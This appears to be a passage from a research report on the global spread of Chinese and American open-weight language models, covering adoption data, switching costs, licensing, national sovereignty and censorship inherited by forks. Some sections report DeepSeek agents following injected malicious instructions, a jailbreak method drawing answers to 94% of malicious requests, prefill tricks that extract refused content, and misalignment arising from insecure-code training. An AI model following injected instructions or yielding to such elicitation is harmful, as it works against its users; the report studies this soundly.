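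The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. Lambert and Brand ask who made the most important language models, and the answer is increasingly Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues ask who supplies open models of all kinds to users, and find that companies' share fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025. For the claim about global standards, the original maker matters more if a model keeps its character when repackaged, and the supplier matters more if the people who repackage it can change that character.

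A model's nationality can be hard to assign. The AI Wire reports that most American releases in 2026 with more than 100 billion weights were built on Chinese models. If an American company fine-tunes a Chinese base model and a German hospital downloads the result, the model counts as American by uploader but Chinese by base model, and neither label describes the hospital's situation well.

### Where American models still lead

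Chinese models lead overall, but not at every size. Lambert and Brand list the most-downloaded models in seven size classes as of May 23, 2026, and American models came first in four.

| Size in billions of weights | Most-downloaded model | Country | Downloads | Tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Qwen3-0.6B | China | 108 million | 11.8 million |
| 1–5 | Qwen3-VL-2B | China | 206.8 million | 39.4 million |
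| 7–9 | Llama 3.1 8B | US | 152.4 million | 30.2 million |
| 10–50 | GPT-OSS 20B | US | 68.3 million | 15.5 million |
| 50–100 | Llama 3.1 70B | US | 21.6 million | 3.4 million |
| 100–250 | GPT-OSS 120B | US | 37.8 million | 3.5 million |
| Over 250 | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 24.8 million | 3.8 million |

The two Llama models came out in July 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released its two GPT-OSS models in August 2025. Within about nine months, each GPT-OSS model had more downloads than any other model in its class.

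To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand devised a relative adoption metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C<sub>10</sub>(b, t)

D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model m had t days after its release. C<sub>10</sub>(b, t) is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among the leading models in its size class, b. A score above 1 means the model had more downloads than that tenth-highest count. Qwen3.5 4B, for example, had 166,000 downloads after seven days, and the tenth-highest count for its class at that age was about 24,000, so it scored about 7.

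GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.2 after 7 days and 20.3 after 180. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, another American model of about the same size, scored 17.0 after 7 days, 19.4 after 14 and 11.0 after 60. The Qwen3.5 model in that class scored 6.7 after 60 days. Among the largest models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand tracked them. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5, scored 20.2 after 30 days, so a general reluctance to use large Chinese models does not explain those two low scores.

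These scores make models look more popular when their size class has few competitors. GPT-OSS 120B's 37.8 million downloads would not have put it in the top ten among models with 1 to 5 billion weights. NVIDIA's whole Nemotron family had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, fewer than Qwen had in an average week of February. Still, the success of GPT-OSS suggests that Qwen's position is not yet secure. OpenAI had released no comparable open model for years, but it caught up with established open developers in a few months. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* cites GPT-OSS as a reason to think that the United States could again have the smartest open models in 2026, even if far fewer people use them.

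### What scientists use

Download counts by country show where a model's maker is based, not where its users are. If most Qwen downloads came from China, Qwen would be a national default rather than a global one. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides some evidence from scientific papers on where users are.

Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of language models. Many matches were false, since "Solar" usually refers to sunlight and "Llama" may refer to the animal, so Dunivin trained a classifier to recognise which matches referred to models. A second classifier picked out papers whose authors had used the model rather than just mentioned it, and it agreed with the training labels 89% of the time. A third removed statements disclosing that AI had helped the authors write. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

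About 40% of these papers use a single family of models. These single-family papers are the best evidence of preference, because a paper that compares eight families includes some of them just for completeness. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the single-family papers used an open-weight family. Qwen accounted for 22.0%, half of the open-weight share, Llama for 8.6%, DeepSeek for 3.0% and GPT-OSS for 0.7%. The share using OpenAI's closed GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%. Closed models still had a majority, about 54%, when Gemini and Claude are included.

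Papers that use several model families are more often about AI itself. Among these papers, Qwen had almost caught up with GPT, appearing in 62.1% compared with GPT's 64.6%. This supports the ATOM Project's point that AI researchers have come to treat Qwen as a standard tool.

Outside China, however, Qwen's position is much weaker. Dunivin estimated the chance that a paper using only one model family uses a Chinese open-weight one, adjusting for the paper's date and field. In 2026 it was 37.1% if the first or last author worked at a Chinese institution, and 9.2% if the paper had no visible link to China. For other open-weight models the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Scientists at Chinese institutions thus favour Chinese open models rather than open models in general, while papers with no visible link to China were about twice as likely to use a non-Chinese open model as a Chinese one.

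The trend still favours China, as that 9.2% was up from 0.3% in 2023. However, Dunivin could establish an author's country for 77% of all single-family papers but only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. If authors whose country is unknown differ from the rest, the true figures could be quite a bit higher or lower. Papers also appear months after the work behind them, and scientists may choose models differently from companies.

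### Open against closed

The evidence so far, apart from the study of papers, compares open models only with each other. A country could lead among open models and still have a small share of the whole market. Hugging Face data can't measure that share, because nobody can download a closed model.

The best recent evidence comes from OpenRouter, which handles requests for both open and closed models. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens between December 2025 and November 2026. Open-weight models processed 31% of the tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Customers still spent nearly three quarters of their money on closed models. If that spending share and the 78% token share are for the same week, customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

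Much of the increase comes from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. An agent resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 when a person was typing. An agent that reads the same 80,000 tokens of code fifty times while fixing a bug uses 4 million tokens, which would cost 48 cents at the average agent price in early November. By November agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. Token shares therefore heavily weight repetitive work, where customers look for the cheapest adequate model.

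Most of those cheap models are Chinese. Seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are in China, and their models processed 83% of open-weight tokens over the year and 87% in the last eight weeks, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Since open-weight models account for 78% of all tokens on the platform, this implies that Chinese open models now process about two thirds of the total. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the weekly top nine, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

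DeepSeek, not Qwen, leads on OpenRouter, with 46% of open-weight tokens over the year but only 31% of the spending on open-weight models. Positions on OpenRouter can also change very quickly. Lambert and Brand found that DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. Xiaomi, which released its MiMo-V2-Flash model in December, rose from nothing to 27.2% by January, though this hardly showed in the download figures.

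American closed models do best where customers spend most. Writing software to a specification is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, at 16.2% of the total. 陈 (2026) reports in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of the spending in that category in November, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

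OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market. According to Yicai Global, its data leave out model developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps. The data therefore miss users of both open and closed models, including companies that run Qwen on their own servers and anyone who uses ChatGPT or buys Claude directly from Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues considered using the data but decided against it, because OpenRouter's customers are a narrow group and its figures favour models that are not available through an API elsewhere. Developers who sign up to a service for switching between models are also likely to care more than most about price.

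In November 2025, the researchers Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue gave closed models a much stronger position, estimating that they had 80% of use and 95% of revenue (cited in Longpre et al.). Open models have clearly gained share on OpenRouter since then, but there is no comparable figure for the wider market in late 2026.

Spending on an open model does not all go to its developer. OpenRouter's customers could choose among 131 hosting companies by the end of November, up from 78 a year before, and several of these companies often sell the same model. DeepSeek's permissive licence lets an American host sell access to DeepSeek's model and keep all the revenue.

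## Does building on an open model tie the builder to its maker?

DeepSeek earns nothing when an American company hosts its model, but it would still gain if builders who used that model found it hard to leave. They seem to find it inconvenient rather than hard. DoorDash, one of the few companies that have given an estimate, says replacing an open model takes anywhere from almost no time to six months. Moving to the same maker's next version would involve much of the same work.

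### What a builder has to redo

Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant on its own fork of Llama and wants to move to Qwen.

| What the company has | What the move requires | What makes it cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Changing an address and a model name | Hosts and serving programs that accept OpenAI's request format |
| Fine-tuning examples | Converting them to Qwen's conversation format | Free training software |
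| Fine-tuned weights | Training again from the examples | LoRA, or distilling the old fork into the new one |
| Prompts | Retesting all of them and rewriting some | Very little |
| Evaluations | Running the same tests again | Automatic grading |
| Hardware tuning | New settings for compression, memory and speed | vLLM and llama.cpp, which run most popular models |
| Staff knowledge | Learning the new model's quirks | Public guides |
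| Legal review | Checking a new licence and a new country of origin | Familiar licences such as Apache 2.0 |

When a company switches models, common interfaces and serving software handle the code and much of the hardware tuning, but they do little to adapt the prompts. An instruction that made Llama answer briefly may cause Qwen to leave out a refund deadline, and the company will discover this only by testing.

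A builder who switches from Llama to Qwen can't reuse any of the fine-tuned weights. Even if both models have a matrix of the same size, the number in a given row and column has a different function in each, so an adapter made for Llama would be useless in Qwen.

But the adapter would be just as useless for the next Llama if Meta trained that model afresh. A company that plans to upgrade anyway should therefore compare two moves, one to the maker's next version and one to a rival. It should choose the rival when

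V<sub>rival</sub> − V<sub>same</sub> > S<sub>rival</sub> − S<sub>same</sub>

where V is what the new model is worth to the company over the time it expects to use it, and S is the cost of moving. Suppose the next Llama would cost $100,000 to adopt and Qwen $130,000, because the staff know Llama's quirks and the lawyers have approved its licence. Qwen then has to be worth only $30,000 more. The full $130,000 matters if the alternative is to stay put. If Qwen would save $20,000 a month, the move pays for itself in six and a half months, and a company that expects better models every quarter might sensibly skip a release or two. Switching costs of this kind tie a builder mainly to an old version, and only slightly to its maker.

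### SEA-LION: five generations, several bases

AI Singapore, a government-funded national programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It has changed base models repeatedly.

| Version | Base model | Origin of the base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (trained from scratch) | Singapore |
| 2 | Llama 3 | US |
| 3 | Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | US |
| 4 | Gemma 3, Qwen3 and others | US, China and others |
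| 4.5 | Qwen3.6 | China |

The first version was small, with 3 or 7 billion weights. According to Computer Weekly, it had a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Meta's Llama 2. A large vocabulary can include more whole words from Thai or Tamil, so the model needs fewer tokens for the same text. By building on other developers' models, AI Singapore gained capabilities it could not have afforded to train, but it had to accept their vocabularies.

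The tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, affected AI Singapore's choice of base model. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, William Tjhi of AI Singapore says Gemma's tokeniser handled the region's languages better than others did. For version 3 of SEA-LION, AI Singapore trained Gemma and Llama further on 200 billion tokens of English, code and Southeast Asian languages, according to its paper *SEA-LION*.

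AI Singapore adopted Qwen even though Gemma had a better tokeniser. In November 2025 it released a version of its model built on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the model was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Alibaba provided technical support, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and ran the evaluation. The model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights on a test of Southeast Asian languages.

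A rough calculation shows why such a switch is affordable. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 100 billion tokens on a model of 32 billion weights take

6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

AI Singapore's training would take about 13,000 hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, which would cost roughly $40,000 at $3 an hour. Alibaba's original training used 360 times as many tokens and would cost about $14 million at the same rate. Collecting data, paying staff and repeating failed runs would add a lot to AI Singapore's bill, but it can reuse the regional data and the tests with the next base model. Alibaba's help also lowered the cost, and a maker that wants to win builders from a rival has good reason to help pay for their switch.

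Version 4.5 probably needed even less computation. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes only post-training, the shorter stage that teaches a finished model how to respond. The model keeps Qwen's tokeniser. AI Singapore could not carry over its earlier Qwen fork unchanged, because Qwen3.6 is a different model.

The change of 2025 was less final than TechNode's headline suggests. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists SEA-LION variants built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma considers such mixing a deliberate hedge against dependence on either the United States or China. But Sharma also warns in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that the hedge lasts only while switching stays easy, and would take an end to the mixing as a sign of real dependence.

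### Cursor: a product built on Kimi

Cursor, an AI coding program, shows how a company can stop depending on closed models by building on an open one. Its maker, Anysphere, sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that this left Anysphere little room to set its own prices, because both suppliers also sold cheap flat-rate plans directly to programmers.

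In March 2026 Anysphere launched Composer 2, which it built by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on a code-heavy mixture and then using reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The model scored 61.3 on the company's own coding test, compared with 44.2 for the previous Composer and 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere did not mention Kimi at the launch. An outside developer identified the base model, and a Cursor employee then said that Kimi accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining.

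The next version, Composer 2.5, kept the same base. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, 85% of its computing budget went on Cursor's additional training. If the other 15% represents the base, Cursor had put nearly six times as much computation into its changes as Moonshot had into the original. Composer 2.5 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of what Anthropic had charged for its closed model Opus 4.6, but Cursor's investment in one particular set of weights was growing.

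Cursor then began to train a successor from scratch. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* puts the computation at ten to twenty times that of earlier Cursor models. Replacing Moonshot's model would not in itself require that much, because part of the increase comes from making the new model much larger. Cursor could instead have repeated its own training on another open model. It could have reused its simulated coding environments, but not the weights it had already trained.

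Few companies could follow Cursor in giving up open bases altogether. Cursor said a shortage of computing power had held back its training, and it solved the problem through a partnership with SpaceX, which bought the company in August 2026. Anysphere told congressional investigators that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", but it had made no decision and set no timetable (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). If it does drop those models, politics and a richer owner will have mattered more than any fault in Kimi.

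### How long does it take to leave?

DoorDash's estimate comes from the same investigation. The food-delivery company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months.

DoorDash also divides work between makers. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* describes a code reviewer that sends simple jobs to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Anthropic's Fable 5. In DoorDash's own tests, this pair did better and cost less than the two Anthropic models DoorDash was using at the time. A company with such a system can compare a new model with the old one on real work and move one type of job at a time to the new model.

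The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House's China committee, is more worried. It compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the warning as saying that removal could take several years and billions of dollars. But the committee itself estimates that replacing forks of a model would take "months of work", which roughly matches DoorDash's figure. This agreement is useful evidence because DoorDash had a motive to understate its dependence and the committee had a motive to overstate it.

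The comparison with Huawei is weak on cost, since replacing a model file doesn't require work on cell towers. It is stronger on the difficulty of finding what to replace, because companies can rename a fork and build it into other products, and customers can't replace a model they don't know they are using. Programmers who chose Composer 2 at its launch had no reason to think they were using Kimi.

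### What the maker gains from other people's forks

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba, Qwen's developer, receives no fees or conversation records from this use and cannot turn the models off.

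Cursor's arrangement was closer to an ordinary sale. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". It also congratulated Cursor and said it was proud to have provided the foundation. A successful fork is good publicity for its base model, at least once people know about the connection. Alibaba Cloud similarly promoted the Qwen version of SEA-LION with praise from an AI Singapore director, which may help the company with other governments.

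The larger rewards come from products around the model. Sharma describes Qwen as a funnel into Alibaba's cloud business, which spends about $17 billion a year on new infrastructure. Moonshot's revenue from its paid API has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. Engineers who learn on a maker's free models also become easier for the maker and its customers to hire.

Models can also create demand for chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese processors. Eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on the day of its release. If builders came to depend on features that worked well only on those chips, moving to another model could require replacing hardware. That has not happened so far. Sharma says adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days and calls today's dependency "shallow".

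The House committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who want to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The quote doesn't show that this strategy has worked. A bank that stores its records in Alibaba's cloud and trains its staff on Alibaba's tools may well find it hard to leave. But the bank could replace Qwen with Llama and remain Alibaba's customer, just as Airbnb can use Qwen without being an Alibaba customer.

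### What a licence can keep

A maker that releases a model's weights can keep some control through the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets most companies use and modify the model for free. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for permission, which Meta can refuse. This affects only a handful of Meta's largest competitors. A start-up that passes 700 million users later can keep using that version.

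Everyone who distributes a Llama fork must also include the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the fork's name with "Llama". The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. If the customer-service company distilled its old fork into Qwen and distributed the result, the new model's name would have to begin with "Llama". AI Singapore's Llama-SEA-LION follows the rule, although the programme also names its Qwen versions after their base, which Qwen's Apache licence does not require.

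Meta can end the Llama licence of any user who breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The licence also ends for a company that sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the company's intellectual property. These terms give Meta real leverage over a large business with lawyers and a reputation, but much less over an anonymous uploader.

A maker can also influence builders through the licence on its next release. Meta can attach stricter terms to a later model, though not to copies of Llama 3.1 that people already hold legally. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3's terms for large hosting businesses. The House committee sees such terms as the point at which Chinese developers start charging those who depend on their models. Builders who dislike the terms can stay on an older model or go elsewhere, so what the maker can charge is limited by how much better its new model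 is than the alternatives.

### Linux and Android

Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, but Android may be the better comparison for a company that hopes to profit from free code. Linux and Android gave their makers very different amounts of power.

Linus Torvalds released Linux in 1991. Its licence lets anyone use, change and sell it, as long as those who distribute a modified version also provide its source code. Torvalds still decides what enters the main version, but he cannot charge users or stop a competing version. Companies that built businesses on Linux made most of the money. Red Hat sold support and tested updates, and IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019. Cloud companies owe Torvalds nothing for the vast numbers of Linux machines they rent out.

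Google gives away Android's code too, but it keeps proprietary the Play Store, Google Maps and software that many apps need. Phone makers need Google's agreement to include these. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, in part for barring manufacturers that wanted its apps from selling any device that ran an unapproved fork of Android. The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022 and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

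In 2019, US export restrictions stopped Google from supplying its services for Huawei's new phones. Huawei could still use Android's open code, but its new phones came without the Play Store, and its sales outside China fell sharply. Google had power over Huawei because, besides writing Android's code, it owned the services and the main channel for distributing apps, and the US government could use that power too.

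The Tony Blair Institute similarly argues that the gains from AI tend to go to countries that build applications and own "complementary assets" as well as to inventors. For open models, those assets include clouds, chips and popular products. No maker of open models yet has an equivalent of the Play Store. A fork of Qwen needs no service from Alibaba, and dozens of companies can host it, so Alibaba's position today is closer to Torvalds's than to Google's. It would become more like Google's if the best tools for agents worked only with Qwen on Alibaba's cloud.

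Builders on open models do, though, depend on the maker for new versions more than Linux users do. Other programmers could continue Linux from the same source code if Torvalds stopped work. If Alibaba stopped releasing models, people could go on fine-tuning the last Qwen, but they would need data, expertise and a great deal of computing power to train a real successor.

### The view from other countries

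Governments outside the United States and China value open weights mainly as protection against being cut off. CNAS (2026) attributes much of the interest in "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control, to unease about American policy. Many countries fear that Washington will change its rules, restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. An order from Washington could end a foreign hospital's access to a closed model overnight, but the hospital could keep running an open model whose weights were on its own servers.

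Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the realistic goal for countries as "AI agency", the ability to make choices in the national interest. Few countries expect to produce everything themselves, so most are likely to combine reliable access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case that access fails. That capacity can include modified foreign open models, and SEA-LION is a good example.

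The protection has limits, because a government that has the weights still needs processors, electricity and engineers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that most European organisations would have to either build the surrounding software themselves, with specialists whom Europe struggles to keep, or patch together other companies' products. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's weights on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure over the chips.

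In *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?*, Lim and Wen (2026) describe AI diplomacy as a contest over whose technology the world will run on and who gains leverage over the countries that depend on it. With open models, that leverage comes from future releases. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on Chinese developers' most advanced weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. President Xi Jinping called for both in a July 2026 speech.

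In October 2026, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examined how an end to open releases would affect AI sovereignty. Countries would keep the models they had, so a hospital's system for summarising records would work as well as before. But they would fall further behind with each new generation of closed models, and they would have less bargaining power with closed suppliers because they could no longer switch to a good free alternative. They would also lose the cheapest way to get a strong model in their own languages. On the rough estimate above, adapting Qwen3-32B cost about $40,000 in computing, while training it from scratch would have cost $14 million, and the best models are now far larger.

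How much a country loses if developers stop releasing open weights depends on which developers stop. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national or regional projects built at least partly on Mistral's models, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM, and warns that many other projects will need a new base if Meta keeps its future models closed. Mistral has since released the weights of Large 4, so a European option remains. If only Beijing stopped releases, AI Singapore would lose future versions of one of its four bases. If American developers stopped as well, it would be left with Apertus, Mistral and the weights it had already downloaded.

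## Do forks keep the values of the original model?

When AI Singapore rebuilt SEA-LION on Qwen, it inherited whatever Alibaba had taught Qwen about politics as well as language. If forks keep this political behaviour, a country that supplies the most popular base models also spreads its values. Forks tend to keep it on subjects their makers never train them on, but makers who dislike it can change much of it. The behaviour is strongest when people write in Chinese.

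### How values get into a model, and what fine-tuning leaves alone

A model first picks up values from the text it learns from. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found state-controlled media in training data. Such text can make a model give more favourable descriptions of the leaders and institutions those media promote. An American developer that trains a model on Chinese web pages may include some of this text too.

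The developer then trains the model on sample answers and on people's choices between pairs of answers. This stage shapes the model's tone, opinions and what it refuses to discuss. Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and a developer can train the model to comply.

The company that hosts the model may add its own filters. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's API. Some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Such a filter does not affect people who run the model elsewhere, but restrictions in the weights are present in every copy, as Liu and colleagues point out.

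Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much of DeepSeek's censorship is in the weights. *Relative Bias* (2025) compared R1 on DeepSeek's own service with a copy on Amazon's cloud. On questions about China, DeepSeek's version differed clearly from a group of mostly Western models, but Amazon's copy did not. *R1dacted* (2025) suggests that some of the censorship is in the weights. It tested DeepSeek's V3 model, hosted on Microsoft's cloud, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. V3 censored far fewer, but it still refused some, especially about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Microsoft has no obvious reason to add Chinese political filters, so those refusals presumably came from the weights.

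Both results could be right if the models refuse a few subjects and answer the rest normally, because an average over many questions would hide the few refusals. A hobbyist's notes on one Qwen fork, *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, describe this pattern. The unmodified Qwen model readily answered questions about Taiwan's status and the dissident Liu Xiaobo, but failed every time on the Tiananmen crackdown. It still failed on Tiananmen after three rounds of training on 492 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

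Most fork makers never attempt such a change. If the engineering firm with the 3D printers had started from Qwen, its examples about printer faults would not have mentioned Tiananmen, so the training would not have pushed the model's answers on that subject in any particular direction. Training can still have side effects. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that became broadly misaligned after researchers trained it only to write insecure code. But a company can't rely on side effects to remove a particular refusal.

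### The US government's test of DeepSeek

The best-known measurements come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

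The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When prompted using a common method of bypassing refusals, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

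CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions chosen to bring out inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and counted how often the answers repeated them. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones, though the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 matched misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

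CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to seek measurements from other groups, but not to dismiss CAISI's. CAISI's figures are also getting old, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers capability and cost but includes no score for political narratives.

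### The same model in different languages

Later tests found an even larger gap between languages. In November 2025, CAISI measured the average share of Chinese government talking points that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking supported. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as for DeepSeek R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI used more questions than it had for DeepSeek, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier 5% and 12%.

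*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found the same split. Six of eight models that gave factual answers in English refused or steered the user when asked the same questions in Chinese. Human reviewers read 32 Chinese answers from each of four models and found propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's (about 30) and 78% of DeepSeek's (about 25). The samples are small, but differences of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. The Chinese models refused even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square. Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, refused more often as the wording became more extreme, a pattern typical of ordinary safety training. The China-specific refusals came mainly from Chinese models accessed through an API, so filters may account for some of them.

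Liu and colleagues tested ten models with requests that differed only in where the events took place. The Chinese models refused much more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse requests involving organising than requests involving criticism, and tended to refuse to help mobilise people even for a peaceful pro-government demonstration. Research on Chinese social media has found that censorship there similarly targets organising more than criticism. Open-weight models also refused more often when a request concerned China.

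Not every Chinese model behaves like this. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) gave 19 models requests based on 50 true statements critical of China and others based on harmless political claims, then compared how often the models complied with each. In ten models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower for the China requests. The study attributes the low scores of two Chinese developers partly to political censorship. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China requests (83%) than with the others (70%), so low compliance can reflect general caution about politics rather than censorship.

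These results weaken the claim that popular Chinese models spread Beijing's views worldwide. A Spanish-speaking user of Kimi would rarely have seen those views, while a Chinese speaker in Singapore or Taiwan would have seen them much more often. The tests mostly cover the Chinese government's positions, so they would reveal little about American assumptions in a fork of Llama or GPT-OSS.

### R1 1776, a fork made to answer

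In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a fork of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to discuss subjects censored in China. Perplexity had a commercial reason for doing this. As Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* explains, a model that avoids discussing Taiwan is less useful to someone who asks how a Chinese invasion would affect Nvidia's share price.

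Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a classifier that recognised text about those topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts. The company fine-tuned R1 on curated questions and answers, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, and published the resulting model under the MIT licence.

On its model page, Perplexity describes *R1 1776*, its fork of DeepSeek's R1, as free of Chinese Communist Party censorship. To test this, the company put together more than 1,000 questions in several languages, and human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity also reports that the fork matched the original R1 on mathematics and reasoning.

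The fork could keep those abilities because R1 already contained most of the information it refused to discuss. Perplexity mainly had to change how the model used that information. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) got a smaller version of R1 to describe the Tiananmen protests in detail by starting its reasoning with the words "I know that."

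Rager and colleagues also looked for refusals that a fixed list of questions might miss. They started a model's answer with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", let the model continue the list, and tested each topic with six ordinary requests. If the model refused at least half, they counted the topic as forbidden and used it to search for more.

They applied this method to a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The model refused none of the ten groups of China-related topics they compared at its original 16-bit precision, but refused all ten after they compressed it to 8 bits. Perplexity's own API had the same problem, because the company had tested the 16-bit model but served customers the compressed one. Perplexity fixed this by April 8, 2025.

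A discussion titled *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* plausibly suggests that the censorship returned because rounding changed the weights more than the fine-tuning had. Suppose the compressed format stores numbers in steps of 0.01, and fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.302 to 0.303. Both values round to 0.30, so the change disappears. If fine-tuning moves every weight by 0.001, about nine in ten will round to the value they would have had without it. The rest will move by a full step, ten times the intended change. Nobody in the discussion had measured the changes, so this is a guess.

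Volunteers do most of the compressing, so a fork's maker can remove a refusal, test the result carefully and still not know how a volunteer's 4-bit copy behaves. The finding comes from one model, though, and compression may change other forks less.

The 70-billion-weight model began as Meta's Llama 3.3, which answers questions on nearly all of these topics. DeepSeek trained Llama on R1's outputs, and the resulting model refused to answer those questions. Perplexity then removed the refusals with further training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it. An American base model can therefore acquire a Chinese model's refusals through distillation. DeepSeek did not publish the training examples, so outsiders can't check whether any of them dealt with politics.

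### Traits that pass through unrelated data

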